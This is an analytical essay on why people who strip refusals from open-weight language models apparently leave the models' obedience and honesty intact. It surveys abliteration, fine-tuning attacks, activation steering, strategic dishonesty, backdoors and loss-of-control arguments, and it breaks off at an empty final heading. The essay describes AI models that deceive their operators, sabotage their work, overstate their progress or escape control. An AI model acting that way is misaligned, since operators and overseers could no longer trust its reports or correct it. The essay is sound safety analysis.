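# Why attackers who hold a model's weights seldom remove its obedience and honesty toward them

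## Refusals, obedience and honesty in a model that anyone can modify

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what text the model produces in response to the text it receives. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. Others publish the file, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, copy and change.

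Before release, developers train most models to refuse requests they judge harmful, such as help with making a bomb or committing fraud. People who download the weights routinely remove this behavior. Models are also trained to follow instructions, report what they have done, and generally not sabotage their work. Whether these behaviors remain when someone with bad intentions modifies the model is a separate question. One argument is that they mostly do, because criminals need a dependable tool as much as anyone else. This argument is easily confused because people use the word "alignment" both for the refusals that are removed and for the other behaviors that may remain.

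### What holding the weights allows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of access to models. Near the closed end, customers can use a model only through the company's app or by sending it requests from another program. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model within limits. Further along the scale, developers release the weights, as with Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek R1. Few of these models are strictly "open source", because their developers withhold the training data and code, but people can run or alter a model without either.

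Weights can also be stolen or leaked. According to the same assessment, no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though closed models are attractive targets because they are on average more capable than open ones. Here, "weight holder" means anyone with a copy they can modify, however they got it.

Which safeguards a weight holder escapes depends on where they are implemented. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or train it to refuse, and both methods shape the weights. A provider can also add controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and can decide who gets access. Filters and account bans are part of the service, so they don't affect someone running the model on their own machine. Developers can publish filters alongside the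 weights, but users can trivially switch them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). System-level safeguards can be separated from closed models too. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with closed American models in July 2026, it ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure their full ability.

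Monitoring fails for the same reason. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that a stripped model on private hardware involves no account, no logging and no provider able to withdraw access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer cannot see what people do with the model or trace an abuse back to its source. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework, publishes frontier open-weight models. Nor can anyone recall a release, a point Casper and colleagues illustrate by contrasting two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight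 model with over three million downloads a month.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to serve and retrain that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Hadley accepts the point about size but calls it a logistics barrier, which disappears as soon as someone with the means offers a stripped model as a service. That seems right, and it means that many people who use a modified model will depend on someone else to modify it.

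### Three things people call alignment

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that researchers use "AI alignment" to refer to at least three ideals. Some call a system aligned when it reliably does the task its users set. Others ask whether the system, in the setting where people use it, worsens undesirable trends in society. A third group worries about future systems that pursue goals against human interests. Work towards one ideal can set back another. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable, but also makes it a more competent adversary if it turns out to have bad goals.

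A slightly different division is more useful for a model in an attacker's hands. Refusal is a trained habit of declining requests judged harmful. Faithfulness to the operator means following the operator's instructions, reporting truthfully to them and not sabotaging their work. The model's own values would be lasting preferences about how things turn out, which shape its behaviour whatever the operator wants. In the blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an AI safety researcher similarly distinguishes "intent alignment", where an AI behaves as intended, from "value alignment", where it acts in accordance with somebody's values, and complains that colleagues who call a model "pretty aligned" often mean only intent alignment.

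"Operator" here means the person whose instructions the running model is meant to carry out. Developers of hosted models use the word more narrowly. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, includes one in which the model weighs instructions from the organisation that trained it, the "operators" who build products on it, and the end users. Someone who runs modified weights at home can be all three at once.

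Suppose an attacker asks for a letter that poses as a bank and persuades pensioners to send in their account details, and also asks how well the letter is likely to work. A model trained only to refuse harmful requests declines. But if the attacker then asks it to tidy a spreadsheet, it might make up the missing figures and say it found them. Training a model to refuse certain requests tells us little about how it will behave with others.

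A model with faithfulness alone writes the most convincing letter it can, then truthfully adds that many recipients will notice the wrong return address. Developers build models much like this for testing and call them "helpful-only". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes them as versions with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. Anthropic uses them to find out what a model could do if it never declined. For example, it used a helpful-only variant of a later model, Mythos 5.1, to test how well the model could conduct influence campaigns.

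If a model has a settled aversion to fraud, but no habit of refusing requests and no particular loyalty to its user, it might accept the job, fill the letter with errors that any pensioner would spot, and tell the fraudster that the draft is excellent. The pensioners would prefer this model to one that only refuses, because a fraudster who is refused goes elsewhere. But the model is sabotaging its operator, and a model with worse values might do the same to a hospital's records.

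So removing a model's refusals does not logically imply anything about its obedience or honesty. The three could still be linked in practice, since the same weights produce all of them, but that is an empirical question. There is some evidence of separation inside models. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, cites research in which models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still register that the bank letter is harmful. This finding alone does not show whether the model would care about the harm or what it would do with the information.

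*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers. The company that trained the faithful model would object to the bank letter, but the person who last retrained it asked for the letter, so whether the model counts as misaligned depends on which of them is the developer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. A pensioner's empty account is therefore evidence of misuse, but it doesn't show that the model disobeyed anyone.

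### Honesty and truthfulness

Reporting truthfully is the part of faithfulness that researchers have most trouble measuring. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the standard definitions. An AI system is honest if it makes only statements that it believes, and truthful if all or nearly all of its statements are true. A model that says a bank branch is open because its training data predate the closure is honest but wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026), a paper on lie detectors for AI, defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false, so a true statement can also be a lie.

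The terms "honest" and "truthful" are used loosely. A text on Claude's honesty reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) explains "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what one believes, which is the older definition of "honest". A bigger problem is that developers often use tests of one quality as tests of the other, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Its example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest models do well on it, perhaps only because they know more.

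Measuring honesty separately from accuracy requires some way to tell what a model believes. Ren and colleagues ask a factual question several times in a neutral way and count the answer as a belief if it stays consistent. Then they put the model under pressure to say something else, for instance by asking it to draft a statement for someone who would benefit from a false figure. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief. Over 1,500 examples, the lying rate ran from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2 among the ten models they list. Those models are old now, and the rates probably matter less than the trend across 27 models. Accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), so a score for one is a poor measure of the other.

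If someone edits a model and its TruthfulQA score drops, the edit may have damaged the model's knowledge, made it more likely to repeat myths, or made it lie, and researchers can't tell which from the score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and calls honesty operationally undefined wherever researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. That is a little pessimistic, because researchers can partly work around the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests detectors for "knowing falsehoods", accepts three kinds of evidence of belief: the conversation itself may establish what the model believes, the model may give a different answer when questioned neutrally, or researchers may have trained the belief into it.

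Even when a test of honesty is sound, we need to ask whom the model deceives. Some prompts in the MASK benchmark get a model to lie to its own user, while others get it to write something false that the user could show to someone else. A fraudster wants a model that lies to pensioners on request but tells the fraudster truthfully whether it did the job. An honesty score that pools the two kinds of lie can therefore fall even if the model is as honest with its user as before.

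### How people change a released model

Tampering covers any change someone makes to a model's weights or internal activity after release. For convenience, this section also discusses manipulation through prompts.

The most familiar method is further training, or fine-tuning. The weight holder shows the model examples of the behaviour they want, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of it. Some versions need less computation because they leave most of the weights unchanged and train a small add-on. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals unintentionally. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless examples weakened a model's safeguards.

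Abliteration involves no training. In many models, refusal depends on a recognisable pattern of internal activity that appears when the model is about to decline a request. A weight holder locates this pattern and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. Early work treated the pattern as a single signal. According to *Fool's Gold*, later analyses of newer models found refusal spread over several signals, and hobbyists and researchers have responded by developing more elaborate variants of abliteration. The edit can also unintentionally disturb other behaviour.

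People can also steer a model without changing its weights. Anyone can try this through prompts, using wording that gets the model to answer what it would normally decline. Someone who holds the weights can also use activation steering, which *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as changing a model's internal representations while it works. The paper lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and instruction following among the properties that researchers have controlled this way. Since that list includes obedience and something close to honesty, a weight holder could try to weaken those with the same tools. No technical barrier protects them, so if they usually survive tampering, the reason must be which properties people try to change and how precisely they change them.

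Refusals are easy to remove. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo even techniques that developers designed to resist it. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that several defences against fine-tuning also failed against abliteration, which their designers had not planned for. Hadley reports a pilot test in which 27 models together refused outright 57% of requests for help with terrorism. Two of them, publicly available builds with their safety training removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

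Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that defenders can at best make the work laborious. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data withstands fine-tuning better, but it limits what a model knows and does little to make its refusals harder to remove.

Some people sell the resulting models, and their advertising clearly distinguishes refusal from obedience. The company Abliteration.ai offers a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on a page titled *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, with the slogan "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't." The slogan indicates what the company thinks its customers want, though it doesn't measure how the model behaves.

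### Three kinds of attacker

The term "attacker" is too broad for drawing conclusions from this, because people who tamper with a model have different relationships with it afterwards.

Some attackers use the model themselves. The fraudster with the bank letter both holds the weights and operates the model. Deceiving pensioners and banks serves the fraudster's purpose, but a model that also deceived the fraudster would be defective.

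Others modify a model and pass it on, by posting it for download, selling access to it or building it into a product. The maker and the operator are then different people, and their interests may differ. Many makers presumably intend to give their users what they advertise. But a maker could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, or a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve the maker while appearing to serve the user. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often reach users through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and that a single actor in such a chain can more easily introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors. Tse and colleagues stress that a single altered copy can reach a great many people.

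Someone might instead give a model a goal and the means to act, then arrange for nobody to direct it after that. The model then has no operator to be faithful to. It might still pursue its original goal, and in that limited sense obey the person who launched it, but it reports to no one and no one can correct it.

One person can do more than one of these things, and many people who alter models are not attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues consider a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose, weakens its safeguards without noticing, and publishes it. An attacker who tries to remove only the refusals may also accidentally damage the model's obedience or honesty.

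## The argument from what an attacker wants

The argument that faithfulness survives tampering because attackers want it has four steps:

1. To misuse a model deliberately, an attacker needs it to do what the attacker wants.
2. Refusals obstruct this, and faithfulness to the operator serves it.
3. So an attacker who modifies a model goes after the refusals and spares the faithfulness.
4. So the faithfulness survives.

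The attacker here is someone who also operates the model.

The claims about what attackers want are fairly convincing, at least for attackers with something to lose. Showing that they get what they want is harder, because people who modify a model can fail to produce the model they intended without realizing it.

### Doing what the attacker wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment closely matches what an attacker wants from a model. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

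The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, and it doesn't require the operator's wishes to be good. If an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, thinking the person likes apples, Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. By the same reasoning, a model that writes a clumsy fake bank letter is aligned with the fraudster if it can't do better, but not if it wrote badly on purpose.

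Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for an AI system to "try" to do something, and even less clear what a person "wants". An attacker can ignore most of this because they need the model to behave as though it were trying to help them, whatever is happening inside it. That behavior is roughly what faithfulness to the operator means.

### Why misuse depends on obedience

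In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that deliberate misuse needs an obedient system. They discuss AGI, which they define as hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. An AGI with goals its designers didn't intend might take power from humanity, and whoever controlled an obedient one might use it to do the same. Catastrophic misuse seems to depend on the AGI being sufficiently aligned, because operators can't get a system they don't control to act reliably on their goals. A would-be dictator, for example, couldn't use such a system to set up a dictatorship. They add that the same tradeoff between misalignment and misuse might exist for today's systems, with less severe risks on both sides.

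Simon Friederich argued that a completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want, which leaves it open to abuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it were aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody outside the group for a user to exploit. But they doubt that this would protect anyone in practice, since many different people could use alignment techniques to overwrite the system's goals with their own. They treat someone who steals the weights as in the same position as the designers, and say much the same of users once a company has released the weights.

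Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's account of current training methods supports the second step. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. They say that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to spread hazardous information, and that harmlessness training counteracts this. They think a model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training. If so, an attacker who damaged a model's helpfulness or honesty while removing its refusals would partly defeat their own purpose.

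Other writers have worried about well-aligned AI in the wrong hands. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "bad principal problem" and recommends that governments stop malicious actors from developing very capable systems of their own. In the blog post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects that researchers can align an AI with a particular person's intent, but is unsure whether to keep helping them do so. These worries make sense only if an aligned system would serve a bad person about as well as a good one.

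A system with a settled goal of resisting misuse might not serve an attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI with this goal would mostly succeed, given its superhuman abilities. But they add that training might instil the goal only partially, leaving a system that follows instructions well enough to be useful but resists misuse too weakly to be safe. Such a system would also be hard to sell, because few people want an assistant that deliberately resists what they ask of it. And some safety researchers aim for "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct a system's goals from outside, which also lets an attacker repurpose it.

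How much obedience an attacker needs depends on the job. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that alignment comes in degrees, and that with a very powerful system even partial alignment might allow a single catastrophic act. Longer plans need more alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where the system's goals match a person's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system's goals change as the person's do. An extortion gang that switches from hospitals to law firms needs dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to make it more dynamically aligned, though they leave open how far current methods achieve this. A model that serves whoever is giving the instructions would suit a thief well, because it needs no retraining to serve a new owner.

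Another doubt concerns the line between misuse and misalignment. People often call a disaster misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if it came about through error. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, finds these categories less helpful in specific scenarios. In her example, Bob is considering an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that AI will control everything within several hundred years if enough people buy such systems, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on making 21st-century businesses succeed. Grace argues that this outcome required both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI.

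Bob's AI has aims of its own, yet it gives him what he wants for as long as he cares about the results. So an attacker can misuse a model that lacks intent alignment in Christiano's sense, provided it serves them well on the things they care about, for the period they care about. A gang that plans to disband in six months has little reason to reject a model that would turn on its users in six years, and even less reason to reject one that harms only strangers. Attackers therefore have a self-interested reason to preserve that good service, but not necessarily the rest of intent alignment.

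### How reliable the model has to be

A simple calculation shows when an attacker should care about faithfulness. Suppose an attacker thinks a modified model will stay faithful throughout a job with probability *q*. If it does, the attacker gains *b*. If it betrays them, by faking results, spoiling the work or exposing them to the police, they lose *c*. The expected gain is *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*, which is positive when

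*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose a fraud would bring in $100,000, and an arrest would cost the fraudster the equivalent of $900,000 in savings and liberty. The threshold is then 900,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.9. The fraudster would gain $50,000 on average with a model that is 95% likely to be faithful, but lose $50,000 on average with one that is 85% likely.

Long jobs are more demanding. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, and a betrayal at any step ruins it.

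| Reliability at each step | Chance of ten faithful steps | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.904 | gain of about $4,400 |
| 90% | 0.349 | loss of about $551,000 |

The 99% model barely passes the threshold on a ten-step job, and an eleventh step would put it below. The 90% model would just meet the threshold on a one-step job but fall far short on ten steps. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that partial alignment might be enough for a single act but not for a long plan. Real betrayals probably aren't independent, since a model with a settled disposition to cheat its operator might do so at every step or wait until it could do the most damage. Still, an attacker who delegates more work to a model generally has more reason to want a faithful one.

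So far every failure has been a betrayal. A refusal costs much less, because the attacker only misses out on the gain from that job. With the same figures, a model that refuses half of all jobs and does the rest faithfully is worth $50,000 a job on average, the same as a model that never refuses but betrays the fraudster 5% of the time. Each percentage point of betrayal therefore costs this fraudster ten times as much as a point of refusal.

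This makes it a little odd that attackers put so much effort into removing refusals and so little into testing for betrayal. They may do this because an unmodified model often refuses criminal requests and, as far as they can tell, rarely betrays anyone. It may also be because refusals are easier to notice than betrayals.

Checking the model's work lowers the threshold. If the fraudster catches nine betrayals in ten before they do any damage, and checking is free, the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.47. A bigger prize also lowers it. If the prize is $9 million instead of $100,000 and the potential loss is the same, the fraudster needs only about a 0.09 chance of faithful service. Very ambitious attackers might therefore accept quite unreliable models.

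If an attacker has nothing to lose, *c* is 0 and so is the threshold, which means any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile, however likely the model is to disobey. This might describe someone who expects to die in the attack or is sure that nobody can trace them. Someone equally happy with any damage the model did wouldn't need it to be faithful. The calculation therefore predicts exceptions among attackers who don't care about controlling the model.

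The loss *c* also includes only what the attacker minds losing, so it leaves out the pensioners' savings. If a model escaped its operator's control and harmed thousands of strangers, a callous operator might count that as no loss. And *q* is the attacker's own estimate, so an overconfident attacker will go ahead with a model that isn't faithful enough by their own standards.

### Wanting a faithful model and getting one

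AI companies also want faithful models, and they don't reliably get them despite having far more money and expertise than most attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them, which nobody had intended. According to the report, it is unclear whether current lines of research will be enough as systems become more capable. More mundane failures are common. According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, current frontier models oversell their work and claim to have finished before they have, although they don't yet seem to deceive in the way a person would.

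An attacker who downloads a model also gets these faults, so the argument can show at most that tampering leaves the model about as faithful as it was before.

The argument also assumes either that the modification is narrow enough to leave the model's faithfulness intact, which isn't true of some kinds of training, or that the attacker notices the damage and fixes it, perhaps by going back to the original weights and trying again. The attacker can do the latter only for faults they can see.

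Refusals are easy to see, because an attacker who asks for something like a fake bank letter gets an apology instead. They can run a few hundred harmful requests through the model, count the refusals, change the weights and count again. A training procedure can do much the same automatically. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of its open-weight model gpt-oss using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could still do as well as before on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This kind of reward needs only a way to tell whether an answer complies, and doesn't by itself require anyone to check that the answer is true.

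A model can appear to comply and still fail its user. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models respond to malicious requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice, even when they have other options, such as refusing. The tendency varied unpredictably between models of the same family, with no apparent cause, but more capable models were better at it. The false answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested, and would probably also fool a criminal who isn't an expert.

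This is the strongest evidence that a model can stop refusing an attacker's requests without starting to serve the attacker, but it has limits. Panfilov and colleagues connect the false answers to a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, both of which developers train for. If an attacker thoroughly removes the harmlessness training, the conflict and the false answers may disappear too. An attacker who only gets past the refusals, for instance with a carefully worded prompt, has less reason to expect the false answers to stop.

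Weight holders also have an advantage over people who use a model through a company's service. Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the false answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its output. Someone running the model on their own machine can read that activity and could train a similar probe. But they would first have to suspect a problem and get examples of honest and dishonest answers, which is a lot more work than counting apologies.

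*Training with Honeypots* describes a way to make this problem worse for attackers. The method borrows from computer security, where a honeypot is a decoy that wastes an intruder's time. The researchers wrote answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical use, and included them in safety training to steer models away from more useful harmful answers. On average, attacks then succeeded less often, and the harmful-looking answers that got through were less useful. Performance on normal tasks held up. An attacker who used the same kind of automated judge to check a modified model could mistake these answers for real help.

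Rare betrayals would be hard to find even with a perfect check. If a model betrays its operator in 1% of steps, an attacker must check about 300 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one betrayal. If each check catches only one betrayal in ten, the attacker must check about 3,000. Yet a difference of one percentage point can determine whether the fraudster's ten-step job is profitable. The job is barely profitable at 99% reliability and unprofitable at 98%, where the chance of getting through all ten steps is 0.82. Few fraudsters will run thousands of careful tests to find out whether their model is reliable enough.

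How well an attacker can check a model's work also depends on the task. Someone who asks for a program to break into a particular computer can run it and see whether it works. Someone who asks for instructions to make a pathogen may have no safe or cheap way to test them, and would need the model less if they knew enough to spot a subtle error. Novices, who gain the most from a model's help, are also the least able to tell whether it is deceiving them.

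Attackers can therefore select for some parts of faithfulness much better than others. They will soon notice a model that ignores instructions or produces obvious nonsense, and most will discard it. They are much less likely to notice one that exaggerates its progress, invents a figure or quietly weakens its work. Whether a model stays honest and avoids sabotage therefore depends more on whether the modification left those traits intact.

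Anthropic (2026) distinguishes "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a user's harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues motives of its own. The distinction appears in an Alignment Science Blog post about simulated tests of frontier models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. A developer would count both as failures, but an attacker wants harmful compliance and should fear agentic misalignment. An attacker who measures only how often a modified model complies with harmful requests learns very little about what else it might do.

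### People who take no precautions

Andrew Dickson raises a related objection in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025). Most research on controlling AI systems assumes that whoever runs the system wants to stay in control and takes at least some precautions. Dickson thinks this is reasonable for leading AI companies and governments, even when they are racing each other, but much less so for the many individuals and organisations that build systems on open-weight models. Some of them may take no precautions, and Dickson thinks it likely that someone will attempt any use of AI agents that is possible, however risky.

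Dickson's concern is loss of control in general, but the objection also applies to attackers. A person can want an obedient model without spending any time or money to make sure they have one. They might overestimate how faithful it is, or expect other people to suffer most of the damage if it isn't. The objection doesn't show that modified models are unfaithful, but it suggests that an operator might be slow to notice if one were.

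When Dickson put the problem to researchers in August 2024, most were less worried about open models than about the companies' own systems. They expected the best closed models to stay ahead, so that any loss of control would appear first inside a company. The world would then have time to react, and companies would stop releasing open models, or governments would make them stop. Dickson sees four problems with this:

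- A company might not tell the public. Even Anthropic, which Dickson thought had probably made the strongest commitments, promised only summaries of its safety tests, and only for models it had deployed.
- Researchers don't agree on what would count as a serious warning.
- Other companies might go on releasing open models anyway, and a single powerful one would be enough to create the risk.
- Governments haven't committed to stepping in. A California bill with fairly modest provisions on open models met fierce opposition from industry.

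In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), Dickson reports that the most common reply is now the stronger claim that closed models will be so far ahead that their owners can neutralise any threat from open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave a version of this reply. He wasn't confident, but imagined that by the time a minor lab released a dangerous open model in 2028, an "army of superintelligences" would already be at work in the economy and the military. Their surveillance would probably expose any terrorist group using the open model to build a bioweapon. Dickson answers that this assumes worldwide surveillance, which no country could roll out alone and few AI leaders are willing to call for. Early forms of the bioweapon risk had also already arrived, without any superintelligences to counter them.

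In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander is less worried about loss of control, although he accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, and expects that to be enough time for aligned closed models to give warning and help prepare a defence. This depends on companies having aligned their own models by then, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to do that. A commenter on Dickson's first post made the similar but more modest point that even if some people run misaligned systems without safeguards, we are better off if the more powerful developers have theirs under control, because they can use them to defend against the others.

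These replies address only whether the rest of the world could cope with an uncontrolled open model. The argument from what an attacker wants gives a reason to expect fewer such models, because even careless people notice when a tool doesn't work. An extortionist who has never heard of AI control will still abandon a model that sends the ransom demand to the wrong company. This reasoning probably applies to most people who misuse models, most of the time.

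The argument doesn't cover faults that the operator can't see, or harm that falls on other people after the operator has been paid. It also concerns typical attackers, while Dickson is worried about the rare ones. If a million people ran modified models and one in ten thousand didn't care whether the model stayed under control, there would be a hundred such people. How much that matters depends on what a single uncontrolled model can do.

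## What the makers of unrestricted models select for

The behaviour people reward when they retrain a model, and the features they advertise when they sell one, are evidence of what they want from it. In published attacks, editing tools and criminal adverts, people work hard to make models comply, and often to keep them capable, but hardly anyone mentions whether the model tells its user the truth.

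### What training attacks reward

One fine-tuning attack trains a model to adopt the persona of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), who credit the attack to earlier researchers, found in *No, of course I can!* that, despite the persona's name, it works mainly by removing refusals from the first few words of a response. When they forced the model to open with a refusal anyway, most of the effect disappeared. The persona is also partly a disguise that lets an attacker use harmless-looking training examples to get past a company's filters, which someone who holds the weights doesn't face.

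In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft made obedience part of the reward. A second AI model judged each response by how directly it addressed the request, how harmful it was and how much usable detail it gave, and responses that strayed from the request earned little reward. The team calls the first score "intent alignment", but uses the term much more narrowly than Christiano does. The score measures whether the text answers the request, not whether the model is trying to help.

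None of the three scores measures whether an answer is true. If the fraudster asks which banks are slowest to freeze a suspicious account, a confident, detailed list with half the banks made up could score well on all three, unless the judge happened to know they were made up.

Russinovich and colleagues' overall measure multiplies the success rate on harmful requests by the share of ordinary ability that the model keeps. A model that complies with 90% of harmful requests but loses half its ability gets 0.45, while one that complies with 60% and loses nothing gets 0.6. They measure ordinary ability with six tests, including TruthfulQA and IFEval, which tests instruction following. So they treat obedience, and something loosely related to honesty, as worth keeping. But the measure protects each only weakly, because if the six tests count equally, a model could lose 30% of its TruthfulQA score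 and only 5% of its measured ability.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) aim for detailed, high-quality answers to any harmful request. They assume that attackers with quite different goals would all want to remove refusals completely, so that the model could help with whatever they needed. They also want to avoid the loss of competence that jailbreak prompts often cause.

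The makers of unrestricted models measure success with an AI judge that checks whether the model refused and then rates how specific and convincing the answer was. A fraudster wants letters that convince pensioners, but has no use for instructions that are convincing and wrong. The judge's ratings agree well with those of human raters, but a person who only reads the instructions can also be fooled.

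*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, has the same gap. It compares six ways of training a model to answer unsafe questions, some of which explicitly train the model to prefer an answer to a refusal. The researchers count unsafe answers and test the model's mathematics, common sense, comprehension and factual knowledge. A model could do well on all these measures and still lie to its user about whether it had finished a job.

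Together, the training attacks fit the claim that attackers want compliance and competence. They give much less support to the claim that attackers protect honesty, because their rewards do not distinguish an honest answer from a plausible made-up one.

### What editing tools hold fixed

Editing tools come closer to protecting honesty, although their makers don't seem to have intended this. *Heretic*, a free program by the developer p-e-w, automates abliteration by searching for an edit that leaves the fewest refusals while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

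The program measures change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the original model gives each possible next word a probability *p*, and the edited model gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the words. Suppose the original would begin its answer to a harmless question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. An edit that changes this to 80% and 20% has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that changes it to 70% and 30% has a divergence of about 0.12. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared editing methods on ten models and selected only edits with a divergence of 0.1 or less.

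A model that responds to ordinary prompts almost exactly as it did before abliteration has probably kept most of its other habits, including whatever honesty it had. This seems a better reason to expect honesty to survive than what attackers say they want, because it applies even if no one cares about honesty or tests for it.

It has gaps, however:

- The measure covers only the first token of a response, which is a word or part of a word. A model could open normally and go wrong later. Young found that a low divergence on this measure didn't guarantee that a model kept its abilities.
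- The comparison uses harmless prompts. A criminal will often use the model for harmful ones, where the tool is deliberately changing its behaviour.
- An average can hide rare changes. Suppose an edit completely reversed a 99-to-1 preference on two prompts in every hundred and left the other 98 alone. The average divergence would be about 0.09, which is still under Young's limit.

The last of these matters most on long jobs, where even rare betrayals are costly.

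Tools also count refusals crudely, usually by searching for telltale phrases near the start of a response. Young cites an informal comparison in which this method found three to five refusals per hundred prompts, while an AI judge found more than 33. In Young's own tests, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about seven percentage points on a typical model. Young points out that an edited model can stop using refusal phrases without complying, or can comply with a useless answer. A tool that counted only refusals would presumably also score decoy answers, like those in the honeypot training, as successes.

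Still, makers compete to do little damage. Young says that most successors to the original form of abliteration try to reduce its side effects. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) ranks tools partly by these side effects, and the two least damaging tools lowered models' scores on a mathematics test by an average of 0.13 and 0.28 percentage points. The makers want the same model without the refusals, and they check for damage mainly where it is easy to measure.

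### Criminals mostly use what hobbyists make

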